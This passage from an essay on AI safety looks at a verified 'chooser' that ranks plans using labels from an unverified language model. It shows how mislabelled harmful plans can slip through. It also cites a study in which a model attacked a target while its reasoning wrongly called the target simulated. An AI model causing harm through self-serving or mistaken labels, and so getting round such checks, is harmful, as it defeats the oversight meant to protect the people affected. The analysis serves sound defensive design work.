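The main objection to a verified chooser is that choosing is the easy part. A short program can compare lists of violations correctly, but recognising that a plan will injure or deceive someone takes knowledge of the world, and an unverified model still has to do that. Wrong annotations were already a problem for Ethan's planner, and a language model makes the problem worse in two ways.

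A language model can propose many plans, and the chooser favours those that look harmless. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model proposes one plan with a minor violation, which the labeller labels correctly, and ten plans that would injure someone. If the labeller misses each injury with probability 0.1, independently of the others, there is about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one dangerous plan looks harmless, and the chooser would then prefer it to the plan with the minor violation. With only one dangerous plan, the chance would be 10%. Asking for more proposals makes it more likely that a good plan is among them, but also creates more chances for a mislabelled plan to be chosen.

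The labels may also be biased towards the plan the model is already pursuing. In AISI's study, the model's reasoning wrongly described its target as simulated. If the labels had come from that reasoning, the attack would have counted as harming nobody, and even a perfectly verified chooser could have approved it.

The same study offers some support for separating the two jobs, because the model often answered correctly when asked the question on its own. A chooser that used those answers would often have had grounds to reject the attack. Adding a second labeller would also help. If a plan counts as dangerous when either labeller marks it as dangerous, and their mistakes are independent, the probability in the example falls from 65% to about 10%. But two language models trained on similar text probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

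Verifying the chooser still has advantages. The priorities are in code that a persuasive prompt can't change. After a bad choice, investigators can read the labels the program received and determine whether the labels or the ranking caused it. Each label is also a specific claim, such as "this plan discloses private information", that people can test on thousands of examples. Testing whether a model's overall choices are ethical is much harder.

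How well the proof predicts the agent's behaviour depends on where the labels come from. Agent-C checks whether a refund goes to the original payment method by looking in the shop's database instead of asking the language model. Ordinary code can often supply the labels for payments, deleted files and access to records, and a proof about the chooser is then a good guide to what the agent will do. But no database records whether a piece of advice is manipulative. In cases like this, the proof shows only that the agent ranked its labels correctly, and the agent may still behave badly if the labels are wrong.
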